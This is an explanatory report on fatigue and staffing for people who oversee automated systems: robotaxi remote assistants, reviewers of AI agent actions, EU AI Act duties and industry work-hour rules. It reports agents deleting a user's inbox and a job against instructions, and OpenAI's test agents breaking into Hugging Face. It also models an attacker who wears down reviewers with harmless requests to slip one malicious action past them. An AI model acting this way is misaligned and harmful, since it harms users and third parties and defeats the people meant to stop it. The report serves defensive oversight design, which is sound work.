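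Whether 43 vehicles are too many for one assistant depends on how often they need help and for how long. If an assistant should be busy no more than 70% of the time, she has 42 minutes an hour to divide among 43 vehicles, or just under a minute each. That is about enough for two 30-second requests per vehicle per hour, but far too little if each vehicle needs five minutes of help. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to reality without the companies' figures.

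An average also doesn't show surges in requests. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 300 vehicles ask for help at once. If each request takes a minute, 70 assistants will need four minutes to reach the last vehicles, even if no other requests arrive. A tired team would take longer. Waiting may be harmless if the vehicles have parked safely, but not if they are blocking a fire engine.

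Under this report's earlier assumptions, Waymo would need about 368 employees to keep 70 assistants on duty around the clock. Giving each assistant a half-hour break after every two hours of work would raise that to about 459.

According to Markey's office, half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, including in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one, and no other company in the investigation had a similar policy. The report gives Waymo's average latency, the delay in the connection between vehicle and assistant, as 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas.

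The report has no findings on shift length, night work or fatigue, although these could matter more than the 100-millisecond difference in latency. An assistant so tired that she needs two extra seconds to understand a scene adds twenty times that delay, and she may also give the wrong answer.

The companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The report doesn't link the assistant's mistake to fatigue, but the case shows that the software's own checks can fail to catch an assistant's error.

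Several companies design their vehicles to stop somewhere safe, typically at the roadside, if they can't reach an assistant in time. This is a useful temporary measure, and vehicles should also stop when the connection works but the assistant doesn't respond. However, this fallback can't protect anyone when the assistant confidently gives a wrong answer.

### Remote drivers need different limits

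Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. A remote driver can't leave one car halfway through a turn to help another, so a company can't staff remote driving the way it staffs remote assistance.

Germany has had an ordinance on remote driving since December 2025. An earlier draft, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), treated the remote driver as the vehicle's legal driver and allowed her to control only one vehicle at a time. She would have to be at least 21 and have held a suitable licence for three years. The vehicle's owner would have to employ enough qualified remote drivers, and could otherwise lose its permit to operate in the area.

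The draft also required owners to ensure that remote drivers followed the applicable rules on driving and rest times. It set no new limit on hours, so any limit would depend on which existing rules applied to the vehicle. Training had to cover workload and its effect on safety, and owners had to check drivers regularly by observing or recording their journeys or testing them in a simulator.

Both the driver and her equipment had to be in Germany, so a company running a night service would need a night shift there and could not use staff who are awake in another time zone. The ministry also wanted the combined video and control delay to be no more than 0.2 seconds, which would be hard to achieve from the other side of the world.

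The draft's requirement for an independent study is more promising for fatigue research. Every owner had to take part, and the study was to include how the work affects the remote driver, with a final report due after 36 months. If the study recorded response times by hour of the day and time since the last break, it could provide the evidence that companies now lack. Anyone planning a service should check these details against the ordinance as adopted.

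### California's thirty seconds

California's new rules cover remote assistants as well as remote drivers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules on 28 April, lists standards for licences, permits and training but mentions no limit on working hours or on the number of vehicles per assistant.

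The rules affect night staffing indirectly. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency workers within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave it. The 30-second deadline rules out relying on somebody asleep at home, so a company whose cars run all night needs somebody awake, in California or elsewhere, to answer calls.

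California has also changed what companies report about test operators. They used to report every time the software stopped driving, including when an operator took over as a precaution, but now report only takeovers that follow a system failure serious enough to affect the driving. The California DMV says the old reports gave little useful information about safety. Companies should still record precautionary takeovers for their own use, to help detect fatigue. If operators make far fewer of them at 4 a.m. than at 10 p.m. on similar roads, the software may be driving better, or the operators may have stopped watching the road.

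A limit on the number of vehicles per remote assistant would be easy to check but could be badly wrong, because one fleet may need help every ten minutes and another once a day. A limit on how long vehicles wait for an answer would be more useful, provided the company also uses practice requests to check whether the answers are right.

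## How do fatigue limits apply to supervising AI agents?

Limiting how many requests each person reviews can help people who supervise AI agents, but it won't make their reviews reliable by itself. In one large test, even people early in a session approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### What the work is like

People who supervise AI agents approve or refuse actions that an agent proposes, such as deleting files, and investigate activity that monitoring software has flagged. They also check on agents that work for hours, often several at once. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to.

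Supervising an AI agent is quite different from watching a radar screen, where the operator knows what an echo looks like and has to notice it. An agent's requests are easy to notice, but the reviewer has to read each one and judge whether it is harmful, often using facts that aren't on the screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That command would look ordinary to a reviewer who didn't know whose job it was.

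Reviewers may also disagree about what is risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* used language models to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who labelled the same 125 agent actions. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. Real people might agree more, but if a team's evening reviewer allows actions that its morning reviewer would refuse, the team needs written rules as well as a roster.

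The work comes in irregular bursts, since several agents may run for an hour without needing input and then all need a decision. Long tasks also give agents more chances to make errors. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. Someone who leaves ten such tasks running overnight should expect mistakes in about six.

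*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes early users who stay half-awake to check logs and step in. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her agent to ask before acting, but it deleted her inbox anyway and she had to run to her computer to stop it. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a person on call for an agent should be able to stop it from her phone.

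### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Neither figure proves people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

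Anthropic therefore ran a test through a research company, which paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, software that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

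| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. An employer who pays somebody to click through the same requests as auto mode may therefore get little for the money.

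Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain much of that drop, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if fatigue explains all of it, a perfectly timed break would only bring detection back to about 17%, and catching the other 83% of commands would need a different remedy.

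I would treat 13.6% as a low estimate for careful engineers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than somebody whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also sells the software that won the comparison. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

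The software makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to engage more when they get fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they spot danger in them, since users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

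People can also respond to more permission requests by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) uses a simulation to work out how many actions an agent's software should send to a person. It starts with a *guard*, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold gives the reviewer more work.

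The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. On her ℓth review, the probability that she catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to her 25th review, 60% on her 45th and 20% from her 65th onwards.

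Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the threshold is too high, the guard lets them past without asking anyone. If it is too low, so many harmless requests reach the reviewer that she is worn out when a dangerous one arrives. The best threshold lies somewhere between these extremes. For the 125 test actions, of which 83 needed a person's approval or should have been blocked, the simulation gave these results:

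| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, checking all 125 actions instead of 80 makes the system less safe, because the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 42% to 57%.

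This result comes from a model rather than a human study, and it follows from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse. Nobody fitted the curve to real people. The model's starting point of 100% for fresh reviewers also looks far too high, since Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. The percentages are high partly because the test set is mostly hard cases, on which the guard performed poorly.

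The model's biggest gap for scheduling is that ℓ never goes back down. In the model, a reviewer who handles 60 requests in an hour ends up as tired as one who handles them over a week, so it can't be used to work out how long a break should be. But it can be used to estimate roughly how much extra staff would help. Suppose reviewers see all 125 actions, each reviewer has a capacity of 25, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list. One reviewer would miss about 52% of the dangerous actions. Two who split the list would miss 23%, three would miss 7%, and five would miss none. In the model, sharing the work helps much more than adjusting the threshold. Real reviewers would still miss some dangerous actions, because people miss things even when they are fresh.

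The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. If the guard sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, an attacker who uses 50 harmless ones has a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer starts making mistakes. A cap on reviews protects against this only if requests beyond the cap wait. If they go through automatically, the attacker can use harmless actions to reach the cap and then get the malicious one through without review.

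### Sending less to a busy reviewer

Security analysts had too many alerts long before AI agents. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. According to the report, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, of which 83% are false. Teams can't deal with 67% of all alerts, or about 3,000 a day. Analysts develop alarm fatigue, much as hospital staff do.

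Conklin and colleagues propose a system for a submarine, where one technician watches for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices while helping to track other vessels. Software would estimate how busy she is from data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 vessels nearby, or three changes of course or speed within an hour, would count as a high load. When her load was high, the software would handle more of the minor alerts itself and show her only the riskiest step of a serious one. When she had time, she would check the AI's full reasoning. The submarine could pass difficult cases to experts on shore whenever it was in contact with them.

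The software would separately estimate how exposed the network is to attack and show her more alerts when exposure is high. It would also record every alert it hid and make her review a sample of them, so that she didn't come to rely on it completely.

Nobody has tested this system with operators. Conklin and colleagues describe the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review as a hypothesis. Their proposed rules also measure how busy the technician is rather than how tired. A deep submarine with few vessels nearby counts as a low load, so on a quiet watch at 4 a.m. the software might treat a drowsy technician as having time to spare. An employer who adapted the idea for AI agents should also account for the time of day, how long the reviewer has been awake and how many reviews she has already done.

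Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, focus more on the roster. They propose compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running work among several people. A reviewer might also alternate between doing a job with an agent and doing it without one, which would help her keep the skills she needs to judge the agent's work. Reviewers should not benefit from the work they approve or have targets for how much they review.

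Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal for setting a cap on reviews is to plant known errors in an agent's work and give the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining when she misses them. This measures what she catches, whereas a fixed cap relies on a guess about when she will tire. But they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the results to judge performance. They also worry that companies may train agents on reviewers' approvals. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, agents could learn to write plans that are easy to skim. They argue for these measures from earlier research and don't test them.

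### Who answered the alerts in July 2026?

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack itself ran from 11 to 13 July, starting on a Saturday. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this account of the response:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
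| Saturday 27 June | An alert reaches OpenAI. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop. |
| Sunday 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI's responders take a compromised internal service offline. |
| Tuesday 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
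| Sunday 19 July | OpenAI gets another alert and investigates. |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

All three alerts at OpenAI came at a weekend, and people investigated each of them, so the company had some weekend cover. Its report doesn't include how many people were on duty or how long they had been working, and it contains no evidence of fatigue.

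The on-call staff saw the first warning two weeks before the attack and judged that the test could continue. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the messages its agents were exchanging. Having more people on duty on 11 July might not have fixed that.

At Hugging Face, the intruder moved through several systems over the weekend. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In a later account, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, warning signals appeared but the system failed to raise their priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on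 any day of the week.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of how OpenAI's staff responded on 19 and 20 July is therefore the company's own.

The speed of the attack also shows why people can't approve every action. noze counts 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about 163 an hour. If each took four minutes to review, eleven people would have to work without a pause to keep up.

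### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about night cover

OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring software finds worrying behaviour by an agent. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

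The rule about pausing is probably the most valuable of these changes. On 27 June the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it should stop unless they can show that the alert is false. This default also suits someone who has just woken up and can't yet think clearly. But if notification and investigation each take half an hour, agents working at the pace of the July attack could take about 160 more actions before the pause. For the most severe alerts, pausing the agents before paging anyone would be safer.

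OpenAI's plan sets response times but no limits on shift length or on how often a person may be woken. It also doesn't specify whether the person paged at 3 a.m. would be working at a desk or asleep at home.

Anthropic describes an auto mode that asks the user for help after it has blocked an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. If it has no way to ask anyone, it ends the process instead. This protects an unattended night run from an agent that keeps attempting actions that auto mode blocks, but not from a dangerous action that auto mode allows the first time.

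### One day's roster

Suppose a small company has five engineers and runs ten agent tasks every night. Software handles routine actions, and the engineers review the rest, taking four minutes per request on average. Each engineer may do at most 30 reviews a day and 10 in a row, and reading the plan for a whole night's task counts as three reviews.

In the morning, 35 requests are waiting from the night before. Five are irreversible and need two reviewers each, which makes 40 reviews. Another 24 requests arrive during the day and 12 in the evening. With ten new plans to read, the total is 106 reviews.

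| Engineer | Hours | Work | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 20 reviews of overnight requests, 8 daytime requests | 28 |
| Dan | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 20 reviews of overnight requests, 8 daytime requests | 28 |
| Ella | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 8 daytime requests, 6 plans | 26 |
| Femi | 2 to 10 p.m. | 4 plans, 12 evening requests | 24 |
| Grace | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., then on call from 10 p.m. to 9 a.m. | Ordinary engineering by day, severe alerts at night | 0 planned |

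Carla and Dan each review ten requests from 9.00 to 9.40, stop for 20 minutes, and finish the overnight queue by 10.40. They judge the five irreversible requests without seeing each other's answers. Thirty reviews take about two hours, so everybody has most of the day for other work, which they should keep separate from reviewing.

As people go home, the agents are restricted first to reversible steps and then, after 10 p.m., to preparatory work. If the software raises a severe alert overnight, it pauses the affected task and then pages Grace. If she hasn't answered after 15 minutes, it brings all ten tasks to a safe stop.

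Because the software has already paused the task, Grace can take half an hour to wake up properly before making any difficult decision. She may still have work that can't wait until morning, such as cancelling a stolen password or warning another company, so she needs the authority and the phone numbers to do it without asking a manager. Each engineer is on call one night in five, and anyone who was up in the night gets the next morning off.

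If Ella is ill, Grace can take over her 26 reviews. If Grace has also been up during the night, the other three can do only 90 of the 106. The company should then start six tasks that evening instead of ten. Each task it leaves out saves three reviews for the plan and about one evening request, which brings the total down to about 89. Requests above the cap wait until the next day.

The cap of 30 is a judgement, and no study has shown that it is the right number. It keeps everyone well below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands. The company can test the cap by adding harmless practice requests that look dangerous, two a day for Carla and Dan and one for Ella and Femi, which fits within everyone's cap. Over 20 working days, this would give 120 results, enough to reveal a large difference between the first ten reviews of the day and the last ten.

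If the engineers catch nearly all the practice requests at first and far fewer later, the company should lower the cap. If they miss most of them from the start, a lower cap won't help much, and the company should change how it asks for approval. For example, it could show who owns the files an agent wants to delete, or ask people to approve more plans and fewer single commands.

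## Should AI oversight law include fatigue and staffing rules?

AI oversight law should include fatigue and staffing rules for the few uses in which somebody has to notice a fault and stop the system within minutes, at any hour. In most high-risk uses of AI, a decision can wait until the reviewer is rested, so rules about shifts would add cost for little benefit. Where rules make sense, a regulator would learn more from testing whether overseers catch faults than from limiting their hours.

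### What the AI Act requires

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or water supply. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The awareness requirement is modest, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions didn't prevent the bias.

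Article 14's only rule about numbers of people covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on street cameras against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Separate checks are a sensible defence against social loafing, but at 4 a.m. both people could still be tired.

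The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to use the system according to the provider's instructions.

Neither article mentions fatigue, working hours or staffing levels. A regulator might read "necessary support" to include enough colleagues to cover breaks. A provider could also write a limit into its instructions, such as a maximum number of alerts per reviewer. But Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so it is unclear how far a provider could dictate a roster.

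*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, the motivation to do the job properly, and self-control, which she lacks if she is exhausted or drunk. Article 14 covers power and knowledge in some detail but has nothing comparable on self-control.

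These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's page, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

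### Guidance and draft standards

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk, rather than fatigue or staffing. They matter here mainly because human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains, so a company can't escape the high-risk duties by adding a reviewer.

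A draft European standard on human oversight comes closer to addressing staffing. Its contents list, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, has headings on overload, the time available to react, and testing for automation bias, but none that names fatigue, hours or staffing. The list also separates continuous monitoring from responding to alerts and from reviewing decisions afterwards, a distinction that any fatigue rule would need. DIN invited public comments until 7 October 2026. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

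The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has been more direct. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls healthy working hours part of the basis for effective oversight. It warns that relying on people to catch a system's errors can tire them, and that vigilance can fall when errors are rare. It also recommends simulated anomalies, such as the fake threats shown to baggage screeners.

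The EDPS's voluntary *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) followed in May 2026. Institutions can use it to check whether each operator has "a maximum workload quota for each shift" and whether those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions get compulsory cool-down periods. It also covers rotating tasks, planting anomalies and having a second person judge high-stakes decisions independently. The checklist lets institutions decide the size of the quota and sets no limit on hours.

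The checklist also recommends that operators do no other work while overseeing, which removes the competing tasks that encourage complacency. But Faas and colleagues, who use the SMART model of good work (stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands), warn that monitoring for long periods can become monotonous and detached from an expert's real skills. An employer can satisfy both concerns by alternating oversight with other work instead of assigning both at the same time.

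### What working-time law leaves out

The AI Act doesn't replace ordinary employment law. The EU's Working Time Directive of 2003 generally entitles workers to 11 hours of rest in every 24 and a weekly rest day. It also limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, usually calculated over several months, though some countries let workers opt out of this limit. Night workers may average no more than eight hours in 24. Those whose work involves special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain may not work more than eight hours in any 24-hour period that includes night work.

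These limits prevent some very bad rosters. But they are meant to protect workers' health, and a healthy worker can still miss an alarm. The directive guarantees a break only in working days longer than six hours, whereas performance at monitoring a dull screen can decline within half an hour. The directive also doesn't limit how many systems one person supervises.

The directive also doesn't count hours awake before work, so Ana's eight-hour night shift could comply with every limit above even if she had been up since the previous morning. Countries can let employers postpone rest in services that must run continuously, as long as workers normally get equivalent rest later.

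U.S. federal law doesn't generally cap an adult's working hours. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires extra pay after 40 hours a week for the workers it covers, which makes long hours more expensive but not safer.

### Nuclear plants, pipelines and railways

Some industries have rules to protect other people from tired operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after operators slept on duty, and in 2008 it adopted binding work-hour limits. These limits, in Part 26 of its regulations, cover operators and certain maintenance and security staff. Federal pipeline rules from 2009, sections 192.631 and 195.446, cover the people who monitor and control gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines. Limits for train dispatchers date from a 1907 law.

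| | Nuclear staff | Pipeline controllers | Train dispatchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum work | 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days | The company sets a maximum | 9 hours in 24 where there are two or more shifts, 12 where there is one |
| Rest | Usually 10 hours between shifts, plus 34 hours off in any nine days | Enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep | The rest of the 24 hours |
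| Exceptions | Waivers to protect safety or security | Emergencies that affect safe operation | Up to four more hours in an emergency, on at most three days in seven |

A 2025 executive order told the nuclear commission to overhaul its regulations, so anyone copying the figures from 2008 should check the current text.

Even the long list of nuclear limits permits a tiring week. An operator who works from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. six nights in a row works exactly 72 hours, with 12 hours off between shifts. Operators on 12-hour shifts must average at least two and a half days off a week or, if the plant chooses the alternative limit, no more than 54 hours of work a week. Under either limit, the plant must give her extra time off in other weeks, but that doesn't help her on the sixth night.

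The dispatchers' rule sets a stricter limit on the length of a workday. Three people can cover a desk around the clock in eight-hour shifts, with an hour each to spare for handovers, but two people can't cover it in twelve-hour shifts. The nine-hour limit is the same for night work and day work.

The pipeline rules fit AI oversight best because they also cover workload. At least once a year, a company must check that its controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. It must train controllers and supervisors to recognise fatigue, and after a reportable accident it must correct any fatigue problem that contributed. However, a company can meet the sleep requirement by scheduling enough time off, whether or not controllers sleep.

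There is little good evidence that rules like these make people catch more faults. Companies can comply with all three sets of rules without counting how many alarms their staff miss at 4 a.m. The randomised airport study by Buser and colleagues is one of the few tests of a limit on monitoring time itself, and it found little support for the EU's 20-minute rule.

Limits on hours can also move the problem elsewhere, as happened with some on-call limits and with the FAA's rest rule. If lawmakers set an hour limit without checking whether trained people are available, the result may be overtime, exemptions or a heavier workload for whoever is on duty.

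### Why employers may not fix this themselves

An employer who puts only one person on the night shift saves money every month, but it may be years before someone on that shift misses a fault. When that happens, most of the harm may fall on patients, passengers or customers who had no say in the roster and no way to find out about it.

The law as written lets a deployer name a competent, trained overseer with the authority to stop the system, but doesn't require anyone to check whether she is on her second shift. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart shows who is responsible for a system, but not whether that person is alert enough to oversee it.

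Article 14 also relies on overseers to address risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. If a safety case depends on an overseer noticing a fault at 4 a.m., asking for evidence that she can do so seems no more intrusive than asking for evidence that a sensor works.

Working hours are only part of the problem. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. Even a well-rested person in that position needs more time or fewer answers.

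### What could go wrong with a rule

People oversee high-risk AI systems under very different working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies its template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. A required break every half hour might suit someone watching a quiet display, but it would be pointless for a recruiter who reads applications at her own pace. The law could avoid this problem by basing its rules on how quickly someone must act instead of listing industries. A duty might apply only if a missed fault could cause serious harm within a set time, such as an hour, and the deployer relies on a person to prevent it.

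The cost to small deployers is harder to avoid. A clinic with 20 staff can't hire 5.25 people to watch one system around the clock. It could use the system only by day, set it to stop safely when nobody is available, or share a monitoring service with other clinics. These options have drawbacks too. For example, if the clinic uses AI to flag urgent scans and switches it off at night, a patient may wait longer for treatment. A regulator should therefore compare the proposed oversight with what would happen without the system, rather than assume that switching it off is safe.

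Institutions will probably just tick boxes if the rule requires only documents. The form in the EDPS checklist has 39 boxes, and an institution could truthfully tick the one for a workload quota even if it set the quota at a thousand decisions a shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with more expensive tests of whether oversight works. Tests are harder to pass with paperwork alone, but managers can still cheat by planting obvious faults or warning the crew. Somebody outside the night team should choose the faults and their timing.

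Even an honest employer could mistake a compliant roster for effective oversight. For example, better rest alone would not have made Anthropic's testers reliable. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Regulators cannot tell from a roster alone whether oversight works, so employers should have to report what overseers catch, including poor results, and use a different safeguard when they catch too little.

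Better technical safeguards could make some human watchers unnecessary. Automatic braking might have prevented the Tempe crash, and auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't go into use until it is fixed. These are good reasons not to require human watchers everywhere. Staffing rules could even do harm if a company spent money on a second watcher that it should have spent on an automatic stop.

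But safeguards have gaps, and companies often rely on people to cover them. The law could let a deployer go without continuous human oversight if tests show that the system reaches a safe state by itself. If the safety case still depends on a person, the deployer would have to show that this person can do the job during the hours they work. The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, a Spanish regulator, follows similar logic, with more demanding checks and governance for systems that people are less able to oversee.

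### Four rules for one water company

Suppose an AI system adjusts the chlorine in a city's water day and night. Alarms catch most bad doses, but an operator has to notice the rest, and she then has 20 minutes before the water reaches customers. The company has six operators to staff this one post. Lawmakers could regulate this oversight in four ways.

| Rule | What the company does | What an inspector can check | What could still go wrong |
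|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hour limits | Limits watches, shifts and runs of nights | Rosters and payroll | A rested-looking roster with an operator who hasn't slept |
| Fatigue risk management system | Measures fatigue and changes the work when it rises | Data and the decisions based on them | Dishonest ratings or too little data |
| Disclosed staffing plan | Reports who is on duty, hour by hour | Whether the plan matches attendance | An accurate plan with too few people |
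| Tests with planted faults | Measures detection by day and night | Results by time of day | Real faults that look nothing like the tests |

*Fixed hour limits* are the easiest to enforce. Their cost depends on which hours the law limits. A maximum of three nights in a row would mostly mean rearranging the existing team's shifts. Limiting each watch to half an hour, followed by half an hour away, would double the staff needed unless someone with another job could take over during the breaks. The evidence for any exact limit is weak, so it would be hard to justify requiring the extra staff at every monitoring post.

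A *fatigue risk management system*, an employer's programme for measuring and reducing fatigue, can respond to conditions at work. The company might collect sleepiness ratings, find that they rise after late changes to the roster, and stop making such changes. This approach suits a large control centre better than a small company, because six operators would produce little data. Some of them might also report feeling alert because they feared losing shifts.

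A *disclosed staffing plan* would at least expose a gap in cover at 3 a.m. It would list how many people are on duty each hour, how many systems each watches, who covers breaks and illness, and what the system does if nobody is available. The water company, for example, might hold the chlorine dose at a known safe level until an operator returned. Gaube and colleagues' template already has fields for responsibilities, monitoring frequency and resource limits. When they used it for a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the oversight to the other.

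The company should give its full staffing plan to the regulator and workers' representatives but publish only a summary, because a saboteur could use the full plan to find out when only one person is on duty.

*Planted faults* measure how well an operator responds to problems, which is what the public cares about. The company could show the operator a false chlorine reading at a random hour and record whether and how quickly she responded. The test would have to stay separate from the dosing controls, so that her response couldn't change the real water supply, and stop as soon as a real alarm went off.

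A moderate number of tests can be informative. If operators catch 29 independent planted faults out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that they catch more than 90% of faults like these, because a team that caught only 90% would pass all 29 less than 5% of the time:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If they miss one, the company needs 46 tests for the same confidence. It should run that many at night, since good results from the afternoon can't show how people perform at 4 a.m.

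Comparing day and night performance takes more tests. If operators catch 90% of planted faults by day and 80% at night, the company needs about 200 tests in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spread over a year, that is about four daytime and four nighttime tests a week. The company should report the results to the regulator by hour and without operators' names, because operators who fear punishment might warn one another about the tests.

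A good score shows only that operators catch the kinds of faults that testers planted. Regular tests also make faults seem more common, which probably makes operators more willing to report them. The company should keep testing after it passes, because detection could fall once the tests stop.

For this water company, the best rule would combine a staffing plan, to show whether somebody is on duty, with planted faults, to test whether she notices them. A company that can't run enough tests could follow simple hour limits instead, which small deployers could apply without a fatigue expert. Working-time law would still apply in either case.

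However, regulators shouldn't set a pass mark immediately. They could ask a few volunteer deployers to run tests for a year before the duties begin in December 2027, then use the results to decide what level of detection is achievable. The European standard could require the necessary reaction time and a maximum workload to be stated, since it would be easier to revise than the Act.

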